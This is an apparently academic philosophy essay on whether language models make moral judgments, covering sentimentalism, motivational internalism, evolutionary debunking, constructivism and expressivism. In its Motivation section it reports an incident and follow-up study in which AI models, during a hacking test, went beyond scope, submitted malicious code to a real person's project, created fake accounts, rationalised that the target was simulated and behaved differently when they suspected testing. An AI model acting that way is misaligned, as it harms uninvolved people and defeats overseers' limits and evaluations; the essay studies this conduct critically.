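Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes language models as lacking emotion but giving reasonable answers to moral questions. If that description is true and the answers express judgments, then emotion isn't necessary for moral judgment. A sentimentalist can reply that the models' competence depends on human emotion. Someone blind from birth can learn from other people that blood and ripe tomatoes are red, and can often work out the colour of an unfamiliar thing from its description, but colour words still have something to do with sight.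 Similarly, a model may be able to identify which acts disgust people because millions of disgusted people wrote about them.

This reply protects the claim that our moral concepts come from emotion, but not the stronger claim that judging an act wrong consists in having an emotion about it. On the stronger claim, a model that has no emotions makes no moral judgments, however good its answers are. Some people will accept that, but they need a reason to think that the model's verdict on Tom's broken promise differs in kind from that of a tired magistrate who no longer feels anything about petty crime.

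Sentimentalists can also deny that models lack emotion in the relevant sense. Disgust directs attention to certain features of an act, makes condemnation more likely and affects judgments about other things. A state inside a model might do the same, whether or not it feels like anything. Several findings are compatible with this idea. Vivid descriptions of suffering make models more likely to break a moral rule, and Cho and colleagues found that a model's representation of immorality lowered its estimate of a watch's price. But a model could also respond this way because human writers do, without any general state that resembles an emotion.

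Researchers could test this by finding a state in a model's activations that might be disgust and suppressing it. If the sentimentalists are right, the model should then condemn eating the dog much less, while its verdict on stealing the dog should change little. If it condemned both less by the same amount, the state would look more like general disapproval. If neither verdict changed, the state would probably be a representation of what disgusts people, which the model can use but doesn't need for these verdicts.

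The dumbfounding results also fail to show what reason concludes without feeling. A judge that reasoned without feeling would be expected to stop condemning harmless acts if reason can't support the condemnation. The models were only slightly more lenient than people, and post-training in tolerance could account for that. Their verdicts on taboos are therefore poor evidence about whether the acts are really wrong.

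Sentimentalism doesn't settle the dispute between realists and anti-realists. If an act is wrong because it disgusts or angers us, robust realism is false. But emotions might instead help us notice moral facts that don't depend on them. Fear helps people notice danger, and a cliff edge is dangerous whether or not anyone is afraid of it.

### Motivation

Suppose Tom agrees that breaking promises is wrong, and breaks them without the slightest reluctance whenever it suits him. We might doubt that he means it. Motivational internalists think this doubt reflects a necessary truth: anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has some motivation not to do it, although other motives may be stronger. Many expressivists use this claim in an argument against realism:

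1. Sincere moral judgments motivate by themselves.
2. Beliefs about facts do not motivate by themselves, but only together with a desire.
3. So moral judgments are not simply beliefs about facts.

If this is right, the expressivists' claim that moral judgments are attitudes or plans becomes much more attractive. Some realists, known as externalists, reject the first premise. They think moral judgments usually motivate people because most people want to do what is right. Other realists connect motivation with rationality instead. Russ Shafer-Landau, for example, holds that people are practically rational only to the extent that they are motivated in accordance with moral reasons, so someone could make a moral judgment and irrationally fail to be moved by it.

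For decades this debate has centered on an imaginary person, the amoralist, who makes sincere moral judgments but has no concern for them. A recent incident provides something like a real candidate. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to push for its acceptance. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

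Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reconstructed the case in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation separately. When asked, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope once about four pieces had been added. When allowed to continue, it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

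All the models in this experiment except Opus 5.5, six of the seven, often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in three models.

They also built 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each model took an attack to its last stage and, when it didn't, why it stopped.

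| Model | Reached the last stage (%) | Main reason for stopping earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

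GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected to. So good behaviour doesn't show that a moral judgment motivated the model. The low attack rates for newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because those models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment.

The questions were about harm, real people and the scope of the test, and somebody can believe that an act will harm people without judging it wrong. Internalism doesn't cover beliefs of that kind. An externalist would therefore need more evidence to claim that Mythos 5 judged the attack wrong and wasn't motivated to avoid it.

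When asked more directly about wrongness in the second part of the dumbfounding study, GPT-5 consistently condemned the taboo acts, yet it often complied when someone asked for help with them. It refused absolutely in a comparison case where the user had openly malicious aims. Its compliance in the taboo cases may reflect tolerance rather than a lack of motivation, since a person can think it wrong to eat one's dead dog and still tell a neighbour how to cook theirs, on the grounds that the decision is the neighbour's.

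In the hacking case, it's also unclear whether the model made the relevant judgment at the time. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In the other runs, the model may have been like a driver who would say, if asked, that texting at the wheel is dangerous, but doesn't think about the danger while texting. If so, internalists needn't expect the judgment to have motivated the model.

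Mythos 5 also often said during the task that the maintainer was simulated. It sometimes inferred this from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and found that all of them supported the conclusion that the target wasn't real. They call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at completing the task. Anthropic saw the same model disregard evidence in a similar way in a separate incident.

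An internalist could take this as evidence of moral motivation, since people who care nothing about harming others have no need to persuade themselves that nobody will get hurt. If Mythos 5 had to conclude that its target was simulated before it could attack, then its aversion to harming people affected its behavior, and internalists require only *some* motivation. However, training may simply have rewarded reasoning that sounds acceptable. In that case, the model's excuses would be part of its writing style and would have no influence on what it did.

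The other internalist response is that the model never made a moral judgment. R. M. Hare suggested that people sometimes use "wrong" in an inverted-commas sense, to mean only what others call wrong. Language models are unusually good candidates for this, because they learned the word by predicting what other people would write. Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If a model's answers and actions come from two largely separate sets of habits, there may be no single agent whose sincerity we can assess.

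This response would be more convincing with a test of sincerity that didn't depend on behaviour. All seven models said that the attack would cause harm, but only Opus 5.5 refrained from it. If all seven had instead said that the attack was wrong, an internalist could say that only Opus 5.5 was sincere. But if the only evidence for this is that Opus 5.5 refrained, then "sincere" just means "motivating", and the first premise of the expressivists' argument is true by definition. A realist could accept that premise and say that believing an act to be wrong is another state, which may or may not motivate.

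If we count the models' verdicts as judgments, externalism becomes more plausible, because how closely the models' actions follow their judgments seems to vary with training. The same may be true of people. Shaun Nichols argues in *Rational Rules* that one basic way of representing a rule automatically motivates people to follow it, so they tend to follow the rules they learn. This would explain why amoralists seem so strange to us without implying that they are impossible.

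In the hacking tests, the attack often seemed to be the only way left to succeed, so a weak moral motivation could have been present but outweighed. A fairer experiment would give a model two equally effective ways to finish a task, one of which it had just called wrong in the same conversation. Even a weak motivation should then make it choose the other option more often than it would if it objected to neither.

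If a model chose between the two ways at random, externalists would have a much better candidate for an amoralist. Internalists could still deny that it was making moral judgments, but they would have to say the same about its other verdicts. Agreement among such models would then not be agreement in moral judgment, and a realist who wanted to use it as evidence would have to treat the models' outputs more like instrument readings than like testimony.

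## Whether training on human text tracks moral truth

A thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature because the temperature causes it. If a model's verdict on a broken promise is like an instrument reading, it might measure whether the act was wrong, or only what people have written about similar acts. Philosophers were debating a similar question about human judgments decades before language models existed.

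### The cat and the proton

In *Ethics and observation*, Gilbert Harman (1977) imagines that you turn a corner and see children set fire to a cat. You see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman accepts that this is a kind of observation, since all observation relies on concepts and theories. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "There goes a proton" relies on theory too.

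The two cases differ in what explains the thought. It is reasonable to explain the physicist's thought by assuming that a proton really went through the chamber and caused the trail. If the physicist's expectations alone explained it equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton. To explain your thought about the children, we need to assume that they set fire to a cat, that you saw them, and that you have a certain moral sensibility. Assuming that the act really was wrong as well seems to explain nothing more. So Harman thinks your reaction is evidence about you rather than about moral facts.

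Harman does not conclude that there are no moral facts. Facts about the average American don't explain any observation either, but we can define them precisely in terms of facts about individual Americans. We can't define colours so precisely, but mentioning them makes explanations simpler, as when we say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. We could likewise have reason to accept moral facts if we could define them precisely in terms of other facts, or if mentioning them made explanations simpler. As far as Harman can see, neither condition has been met.

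### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. We think we have reason to stay alive, look after our children and return favours, and creatures that thought the opposite would have left few descendants. If we had evolved to be more like lions, males might feel that killing another male's offspring was sometimes called for, and our considered moral views would have been different too. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, and argues only that if they are roughly right, realists have a problem.

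Realists have to explain how natural selection is related to moral truths that don't depend on what anyone values. If there is no relation, selection affected our values as wind and tides affect a boat bound for Bermuda, which might get there, but only by luck. Street argues that reflection can't correct those values, because people can only test some of their moral judgments against others. If most of their judgments are unreliable, so are the ones they use for testing.

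Another possibility is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street treats this "tracking account" as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. On the simpler hypothesis, the judgment that we should help those who help us was useful because it led people to return favours, whether or not it was true. This hypothesis doesn't require moral facts, and it also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as caring less about outsiders. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (2015), Artiga defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

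Naturalists can reply that people could have evolved to detect a natural property, just as they evolved to detect predators. But naturalists also have to say which natural property wrongness is. They would work that out by consulting their moral judgments, and Street's question applies to those judgments as well.

Street concludes that the dilemma arises for any cause of moral judgments, Darwinian or not, that meets two conditions. Its influence must be so extensive that treating it as a distortion would lead to scepticism, and there must be a better scientific explanation of its effects than that it tracked the truth.

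### The same arguments applied to a model

Training seems to meet both conditions. A model has no moral views before training, so if training distorts its views, it distorts all of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a document, whether or not the document is true. If the corpus consistently stated that promises made on Tuesdays don't bind, the model would learn that. Later training rewards answers that people or other models prefer. Harman's kind of explanation is also easy to give. The model condemns Tom because the people who wrote its training text condemn people like Tom, and because its trainers approved of answers that condemn them.

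Street has to speculate about the lives of our ancestors, whereas anyone can read the data and code behind a model like Olmo 3. This is one thing models add to the older debate, and it makes the following argument tempting:

1. Training text and trainers' preferences fully explain a model's moral judgments.
2. That explanation mentions no moral facts.
3. So a model's moral judgments are not evidence of moral facts.
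4. Evolution and upbringing explain people's moral judgments in the same way, so those are not evidence of moral facts either.

The same reasoning would discredit a model's answers about chemistry. A model can produce the correct answer that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Its training text fully explains that answer, and its developers rewarded it for predicting chemists' sentences, not for being right about water. But chemists wrote those sentences because someone had boiled water at altitude, so the explanation includes boiling water if we trace it back beyond the text.

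Let T be the truth about some yes-or-no question, H what people wrote about it, and M the model's answer. If T affects M only through H, then someone who already knows H learns nothing more about M from T:

P(M | H, T) = P(M | H).

But someone who doesn't know H can still learn about T from M. Suppose the human sources are right with probability r, and the model reproduces their answer with probability c, whether or not it is correct. The model is right when it copies a truth or miscopies a mistake, so its probability of being right is

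rc + (1 − r)(1 − c).

On a yes-or-no moral question, c is the probability that the model copies the verdict in human text, whether or not that verdict is right, and r is the probability that the verdict is right. If c is 0.95 and r is 0.90, the model is right 86 per cent of the time. If r is 0.50, the model is right 50 per cent of the time, however faithfully it copies.

A language model's moral judgments are as reliable as the human text it learned from. Finding out how the model learned does not make that text less reliable, so this finding cannot debunk the moral beliefs of the people who wrote it. The model's fluency does not make the text more reliable either.

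*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives an example in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If we change the example so that a botanist designed the pill to convey the results of a survey, learning about the pill would give you no reason to drop the belief. Training a model is like making a pill out of human writing, and we can't tell whether that writing is reliable without looking at how people came to write it.

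The argument therefore fails at its third step, because a model's judgment can be evidence of a fact even when training fully explains the judgment. The fourth step relies on the same inference, so Harman's and Street's challenges to human judgment are about as strong as before. Models do show, however, that a process can pass on true judgments even when their truth plays no role in it. Street could call this indirect tracking. But natural selection, unlike training, had no earlier moral judgments to copy, so realists still need to explain how our ancestors came to have true ones.

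### Chemistry, astrology, etiquette and chess

A model can also become fluent in a subject that describes nothing real, such as astrology. Asked about someone born with Saturn in the seventh house, it can predict a late or serious marriage, as an astrologer would. It can also interpret a horoscope that nobody has cast before. Astrology has a version of supervenience, since two people born at the same time and place have the same horoscope. Its rules also give a learner a pattern to find. So success on new cases doesn't show that a subject describes independent facts.

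Other subjects do contain truths, but people's customs or rules settle what they are.

| Subject | What makes its claims true | View of morality it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | How substances behave, whatever anyone thinks | Naturalist realism |
| Astrology | Nothing, because the planets lack the supposed influence | Error theory |
| Etiquette | Local custom | Relativism |
| Chess | What follows from rules that people adopted | Constructivism |

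Etiquette and chess are largely safe from debunking. Dale and Saad point out that nobody can debunk facts about etiquette by showing that they come from our attitudes, because everyone already thinks that different attitudes would have produced different facts. People can still make mistakes, as when a chess player overlooks a forced checkmate, even though humans invented the rules that make it a checkmate.

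Evidence from outside the text separates chemistry from astrology. Someone who has read neither can test a claim about boiling water with a thermometer, or check whether couples with compatible signs stay married longer. Astrological predictions like this one do badly. The behaviour of substances also partly explains why chemistry books contain the claims they do. Astrology books can be explained by tradition, paying customers and readers who recognise themselves in vague descriptions, without supposing that the planets have any influence.

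Morality would be like chemistry if moral facts helped explain why people wrote what they did, and if moral claims could be checked without just consulting more moral opinion. It would be like astrology if moral claims purported to describe independent facts but interests, feelings and customs explained everything people have written about morality.

Unlike astrology, the claim that Tom was wrong to break his promise has not failed any tests, because it makes no obvious prediction. Moral naturalists can supply one by saying that if wrongness is damage to trust, people who learn what Tom did should trust him less, which a psychologist could test. But a sceptic could accept the result and still deny that damaging trust is what makes an act wrong.

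### Moral facts in the history of the text

Some realists would argue that a model could learn moral truths from testimony, just as most people learn about atoms from teachers and books. A model that has never been betrayed by a friend could still have learned that betrayal is wrong. But for testimony to pass on this knowledge, someone must first have discovered that betrayal is wrong without being told, and Harman and Street doubt that anyone did.

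Nicholas Sturgeon argues that moral facts explain some of our judgments. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out his test. Suppose you see children burning a cat and judge that they are acting wrongly. If the wrongness is irrelevant to why you made that judgment, you would have made it even if they had not been acting wrongly. But in that case, by supervenience, something else about the scene would also have been different. They might have been stroking the cat, and you would not have condemned them. Sturgeon concludes that the wrongness is relevant to why you made the judgment.

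Harman may instead have meant that you would still have condemned the burning if it had not been wrong but everything non-moral had stayed the same. Sturgeon accepts this, but replies that it requires us to imagine that our moral assumptions are wildly mistaken. If physical theory were wildly mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, a physicist who saw a trail would still have thought that a proton went by. Sturgeon therefore thinks ethics is no worse off than physics.

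One of Sturgeon's examples could apply to a training corpus. Slavery is ancient, but vigorous and fairly widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and the French- and English-speaking parts of North America. According to Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), Sturgeon holds that this opposition arose partly because slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America. If he is right, some of the abolitionist writing that models learn from exists because of a moral fact.

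A critic could say that the greater suffering explains the opposition, and that calling it morally worse adds nothing. Sturgeon answers a similar objection to his claim that Hitler's moral depravity explains what Hitler did. The objection is that Hitler's beliefs and desires explain it instead. Sturgeon replies that having those beliefs and desires is what made Hitler depraved, so the explanations don't compete. This reply is attractive to people who already think that moral facts consist in natural ones, but it doesn't help non-naturalists, who think that wrongness is something beyond the natural facts.

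Researchers can run Sturgeon's test as an experiment on models by rewriting Tom's case so that his friend releases him from the promise, then checking whether the model still condemns him. Sauter and Schirmer found that models do respond to morally relevant changes, though often modestly. Models can also reverse their choices when only the wording changes, and Sturgeon's explanation doesn't fit those reversals.

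But an astrologer can pass the same test. If we grant that this afternoon is bad for travel because of where the Moon is, then had the afternoon been good for travel, the Moon would have been somewhere else and the astrologer would have given different advice. So the test shows that a judgment responds to whatever would make it true according to some theory, but not that the theory is correct. A realist can say that we have good reasons to reject the theory behind astrology and no equally good reasons to reject morality. That may be true, but then the case for moral facts rests on those reasons rather than on the test.

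Moral facts might still be useful in explanations, as Harman thinks colours are. If nobody can state in non-moral terms what wrong acts have in common, "it condemns acts that are wrong" could be the best short description of how a model treats new cases. However, "it condemns acts that its sources and trainers call wrong" is nearly as short, and it should predict better whenever the two differ. For example, a model trained entirely on slaveholders' writings would probably defend slavery.

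### Third-factor explanations

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists must explain why people's normative beliefs correlate with independent truths, but his explanation doesn't require moral facts to cause anything. He proposes a pre-established harmony, like that of two clocks that show the same time because one person set both. Evolution plays a similar part to that person. Suppose that survival is good whatever anyone thinks. Selection led people to value what helps them survive, so their values will tend to agree with the moral truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version based on cooperation and social bonds. A model that learned from human writing would inherit this agreement between human values and moral truth.

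The obvious objection is that this explanation assumes a moral claim, that survival or cooperation is good, to defend our moral beliefs. An astrologer could similarly assume that Mars's red color gives it power over war. The color might also have led people to associate Mars with war, so their ancient beliefs would be true even if Mars had no influence on the people who formed them. The astrologer's explanation works if we grant its assumption, but nobody should accept it.

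Realists can reply that people can't defend the reliability of their senses without relying on their senses either. According to Harvard University's *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a common related reply is that Street's argument would also rule out independent facts about what we have reason to believe. Those facts seem too much to give up, but Street thinks the dilemma does extend to them. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other side if it is false. He concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced.

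These replies weaken the demand for a justification that assumes nothing. But they don't give morality the same standing as chemistry, because any sufficiently coherent belief system could use them. The difference between third-factor accounts of morality and the story about Mars is that we have independent evidence against astrology.

Realists have also suggested that moral insight is a by-product of some other ability, as the ability to do astrophysics presumably is. Street answers that such a specialised capacity could no more arise by accident than the human eye could. Language models support Street's view that a by-product of this kind needs some connection with its subject. Training them to predict words produced systems that can analyse dilemmas because the text was full of people analysing dilemmas. Realists still have to say what the connection was for our ancestors.

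### Bad moral reasoning in the corpus

Language models train on internet text that contains a lot of bigotry, spite and self-serving excuses. Lazar asks why models learn good moral reasoning from data with so much bad reasoning, and whether post-training draws out knowledge latent in the pretrained model.

A realist might hope that a model that favours common answers will be right more often than the typical writer. This could happen if writers judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If nine people judge a question independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 73 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, that falls to about 27 per cent. But people in the same society don't make mistakes independently. In a slaveholding society, most published writers might share the same error, and a model that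 followed the majority would repeat it.

It seems more likely that models learn bad moral reasoning as well as good, since a base model can imitate a bigot as readily as a philosopher. Post-training then makes the model respond like a careful adviser by default. This ability seems to come partly from pretraining, because Del Pinal and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples to make a model safer in general, and Alizadeh and colleagues obtained useful moral labels from base models without human labelling.

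Selection in post-training can thus explain much of the puzzle, but developers and raters reward answers they consider good, and readers with similar standards then find the results impressive. A company could train a model on the work of respected astrologers and get one that interprets horoscopes much better, by astrologers' standards, than most of the astrology in its corpus. No program can check moral answers the way it can check mathematical ones, so post-training can make a model reason well by our standards whether or not those standards are correct.

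### Giving AI systems values that may be mistaken

If debunking arguments undermine human values, developers who train AI systems to share those values have a practical problem. Dale and Saad call the arguments extremely controversial, but think that even unsound ones can change how confident people should be in different moral views.

On the most ambitious version of the argument, our values are hopelessly mistaken and there is no sensible answer to which values we should give an AI. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, would not help, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgment. More limited arguments, such as those against favouring our own species, leave other values intact, so our mistakes could still be corrected.

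A system trained to imitate people will handle debunking arguments only as well as those people do. Developers could try to choose people who handle them well, but experts disagree about what that involves, so there is no uncontroversial dataset to copy. Human feedback has a similar weakness. Dale and Saad say it would be foolhardy to base a high-stakes decision on how untrained adults respond to such arguments. They would rather have systems change their values too little than too much, since a mistaken change could make a powerful system dangerous, whereas people can correct a system that is slow to change.

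They also propose a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when a large share of its members agreed. They hope that an argument that misleads one member will fail to persuade the others. For example, they suggest training three copies of GPT-4 to take different philosophical positions. However, copies of one model share the same pretraining text, so they might make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then offer less protection than it appears to.

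Dale and Saad also suggest that an AI system might apply a debunking argument to itself, a possibility that Harman and Street had no reason to consider. It might do so because it can learn that people chose its values and that they often influence one another in ways unrelated to truth. Dale and Saad compare this to families, politics and religion, where training people to pursue a goal sometimes backfires, often because the people trained come to think that they know better than their trainers or that their trainers influenced them unduly.

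A system trained on human text shouldn't abandon its values merely because it got them from people, any more than it should abandon its beliefs about chemistry. It would need a reason to think those people's values were unreliable. If it accepted Street's argument that they were, it would have trouble finding better ones, because it would have to judge the alternatives by standards it had learned from the same people.

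## How constructivists, expressivists and error theorists read the evidence

Street's dilemma is a problem only for people who think moral truth is independent of what anyone values. Anti-realists reject that view, so they don't have to explain how human writing came to match independent moral facts. They still have to explain what a model has learned when it learns to call Tom's broken promise wrong, and their answers differ a good deal.

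### Morality as a practice recorded in language

On one view, people make morality together, largely in words, and the training corpus records the process. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) defend a version of this in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*. They call values such as fairness "social objects", which exist only because communities have a history of talking and acting in certain ways. A child learns what fairness is by picking up many connections, for example that effort deserves reward, and later adds to the practice by protesting "That's unfair!" A language model picks up similar connections from text. Pock and colleagues conclude that even a model with no training in good behaviour grasps morality "in concept".

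On this view, the corpus is more like the minutes of a club than a chemistry book. The members create a rule by voting for it, and anyone who has read all the minutes knows what the rules are. If morality works like that, there is much less reason to ask whether a model's sources were reliable.

Pock and colleagues therefore suggest that some judgments most engineers would treat as mistakes may reveal moral outlooks that some people really have. An example would be a system like Delphi judging that there is nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news. Pock and colleagues also think that training on human ratings removes much of this variety of outlooks and leaves mainly the values of whoever did the training.

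Yet they call society itself unfair and unjust, which is hard to reconcile with their theory. If the practice determines what counts as fair, it's unclear what standard could make the practice itself unfair. They can reply that the practice includes its own critics, since the corpus contains writing by abolitionists as well as slaveholders. But a record of that argument isn't enough to establish that the abolitionists were right.

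The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes David Copp's view that the true moral standards are those it would be rational for a society to choose, given its needs, values and circumstances. On this view, a society can be wrong about its own morality. To judge well, a model would have to work out which rules would serve people's needs, not just know which rules they already have.

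### Agreement and reflective equilibrium

John Rawls brought the word "constructivism" into moral theory in lectures in 1980. He thought political arguments reach a stalemate when each side claims to see the moral truth and accuses the other of blindness. He proposed looking instead for principles that free and equal people would agree to under fair conditions, such as not knowing whether they are rich or poor.

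T. M. Scanlon applies a similar idea to individual acts. He holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Tom could not reasonably reject a principle against breaking a promise to help someone in order to see a film, because following it would only mean missing an evening's entertainment.

Rawls also described a method for testing principles, called reflective equilibrium. We start with confident judgments about cases and look for principles that would explain them. When a judgment and a principle conflict, we revise whichever we are less sure of, and we continue until everything fits. Someone might begin with the principle that promises always bind, notice that it would require a robbery victim to keep a promise to pay the mugger, and change the principle. Someone else might think it fine to give jobs to relatives, then drop that judgment because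 it conflicts with a principle of equal opportunity.

People do much of this in public, in court judgments, advice columns and philosophy papers, so a model's training data includes many examples. For Rawls and Scanlon, the model doesn't have to be a party to the agreement to work out what people would agree to.

Reflective equilibrium needs judgments to start from, however, and a model that reverses its choice when someone rewords the question has no obvious starting point. The method is meant to resolve such conflicts, but a model could resolve this one by giving up either choice. Researchers could show copies of one model the same set of its conflicting verdicts in different orders, ask each copy to make them consistent, and compare the results. If the order decided the outcome, coherence alone would not be enough to identify the right answer.

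The procedure also relies on a notion of what is reasonable, and realists can ask where that notion comes from. Scanlon is a constructivist only about right and wrong, and denies that all truths about reasons are constructed. According to Christine Korsgaard, realists think a procedure is correct because it leads to the moral truth, whereas constructivists think an answer is true because the correct procedure leads to it. A model that carried out the procedure perfectly would give the same answers whichever view is right.

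### Whose standpoint?

Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, argues that constructivism should be defined by the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who values things, rather than by a procedure. On this view, what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from their values together with the non-moral facts. Suppose Tom values his friendship above almost everything and wrongly believes that his friend won't mind if he breaks a promise. He still has a strong reason to keep it, whether he realises it or not.

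Street accepts the uncomfortable consequence that an ideally coherent Caligula who valued other people's suffering above everything else would have reason to torture them. Philosophers call her view Humean because she agrees with David Hume that reason alone cannot tell us what to value.

Korsgaard's more ambitious Kantian view starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. They often answer by appealing to a role they identify with, such as artist or citizen. But a role gives someone reasons only if they endorse it on reflection, so Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must value the capacity for reflection, both in themselves and in other people. On her view, a mafioso who lives by loyalty to his gang cannot justify his conduct by principles everyone could share, and to that extent he fails as a rational agent. Critics reply that a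 condition of something's value need not be valuable itself. A cure, for example, is valuable only because there is a disease, but that doesn't make the disease valuable.

Both views can explain why moral judgment is learnable from text, since people often write about what they value and what follows from it. But they tie moral reasons to agents with a standpoint, and it's doubtful that a language model has one. A base model can work out what Caligula should do given his values and what a nurse should do given hers without holding either set of values itself.

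Post-training gives the model a more settled character, but perhaps not settled values. Yu and colleagues cite a 2022 finding of "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. Those models are old, but Ajayi and colleagues found inconsistent preferences in much newer ones.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, describe what more a system would need, using Rawls's idea that a person has two moral powers. The first is a sense of justice, which includes acting *from* fair principles rather than merely in line with them. They interpret this as robustness, because someone who acts from a principle keeps to it when it stops being convenient. Researchers could test for it by giving a system a vote in a simulated democracy, first as part of the majority and then as part of the minority.

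The second power is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a conception of the good need not be about feelings, in reply to the objection that nothing can be good for a system without them. An artist, for example, may care only about the work and not about being happy. They conclude that a system without feelings could in principle have both powers, but they don't think current systems have them or that future ones will acquire them unless developers design for it.

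If that is right, current models mostly report our reasons. The reports may be accurate, but this affects what a constructivist can expect of the models themselves. In later work, Street explores the idea that every agent faces the problem of attachment and loss, and that an ethics of compassion is the best solution. A system attached to nothing would not have this problem, so her argument would give it no reason to be compassionate, even if it could explain well why we have one.

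Training a system to have Caligula's aims and then letting it reflect might not settle the dispute between Street and Korsgaard. If the system came to respect other people, Street could say that it had learned this from human writing, and if it did not, Korsgaard could say that it was failing as an agent.

### Whether models could have an ethics of their own

Lu asks when an AI system would have an ethics of its own, rather than one its designers gave it. Lu sets three conditions, defined by what the system can do, and leaves open whether it feels anything. The system must reason morally, which includes working out for itself which principles to follow. It must intend to act on those principles. It must also reflect on its moral framework and revise it when it finds inconsistencies.

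Lu supports these conditions by comparing AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People explained Deep Blue's success by its speed and the rules its programmers had written. AlphaGo found strategies that professional Go players then studied and adopted, which made it natural to say that it understood the game. Lu thinks a system could earn similar credit in ethics by responding to new cases in new ways, developing principles nobody supplied, and influencing people who could learn from it.

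Lu's claim that current models don't reason morally depends heavily on the first condition. Zhu and Lazar define moral reasoning as identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing these, and recommending an action that fits. Models clearly do the first two and, to some extent, the others. Lu could accept all of this, because none of it requires a model to derive its own principles.

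But Lu's definition excludes a lot of what we normally call moral reasoning. A nurse deciding whether to tell a frightened patient the whole truth is reasoning morally, even if she has never asked where her principles come from. It would be more accurate to say that current models reason morally but haven't shown they can work out their own principles. The experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues supports that narrower claim, since each version of their model took on the ethical outlook of its training examples.

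Lu also cites evidence that correct written reasoning is only weakly related to correct answers, which is a good reason not to treat that reasoning as a record of what happened inside the model. However, Ajayi and colleagues found that models usually chose more coherently when they could reason first, so the reasoning seems to have some effect. Zhu and Lazar leave open whether models make their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

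Getting its principles from others can't disqualify a model, because people get their first principles from parents and teachers. It matters more whether the person or model can later revise those principles. To test this, researchers could show a model several of its own conflicting verdicts and ask it for a principle that resolves them. They could then check whether it followed that principle in unfamiliar cases, including some where this made its task harder. A model that stated a good principle and then ignored it would fail Lu's second condition.

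### Expressivism and the brother who lies

Expressivists can say that a model learns the pattern in people's approval and disapproval without learning any moral facts. But people also write as though they were describing moral facts. They say that slaveholders were mistaken, or that an act would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it. Models have learned to write this way too, and a realist might take that as a sign that moral language describes facts.

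Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism is an attempt to explain such talk using only attitudes. When someone says that Tom's act would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it, Blackburn thinks they are imagining a town where nobody minds broken promises and disapproving of what Tom does there. The disapproval is the speaker's own, so it doesn't depend on what the people in the town feel. If he's right, people who were only expressing attitudes would write much as realists do, and a model trained on their writing would too.

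Peter Geach raised a problem about logic, which philosophers call the Frege-Geach problem because he drew on Gottlob Frege. Consider this argument:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is valid. Someone who asserts the first line may be expressing disapproval of lying, but a person can accept the second line without disapproving of anything. If "lying is wrong" means different things in the two lines, the argument fails in the same way as this one: the money is in the bank, banks are beside rivers, so the money is beside a river.

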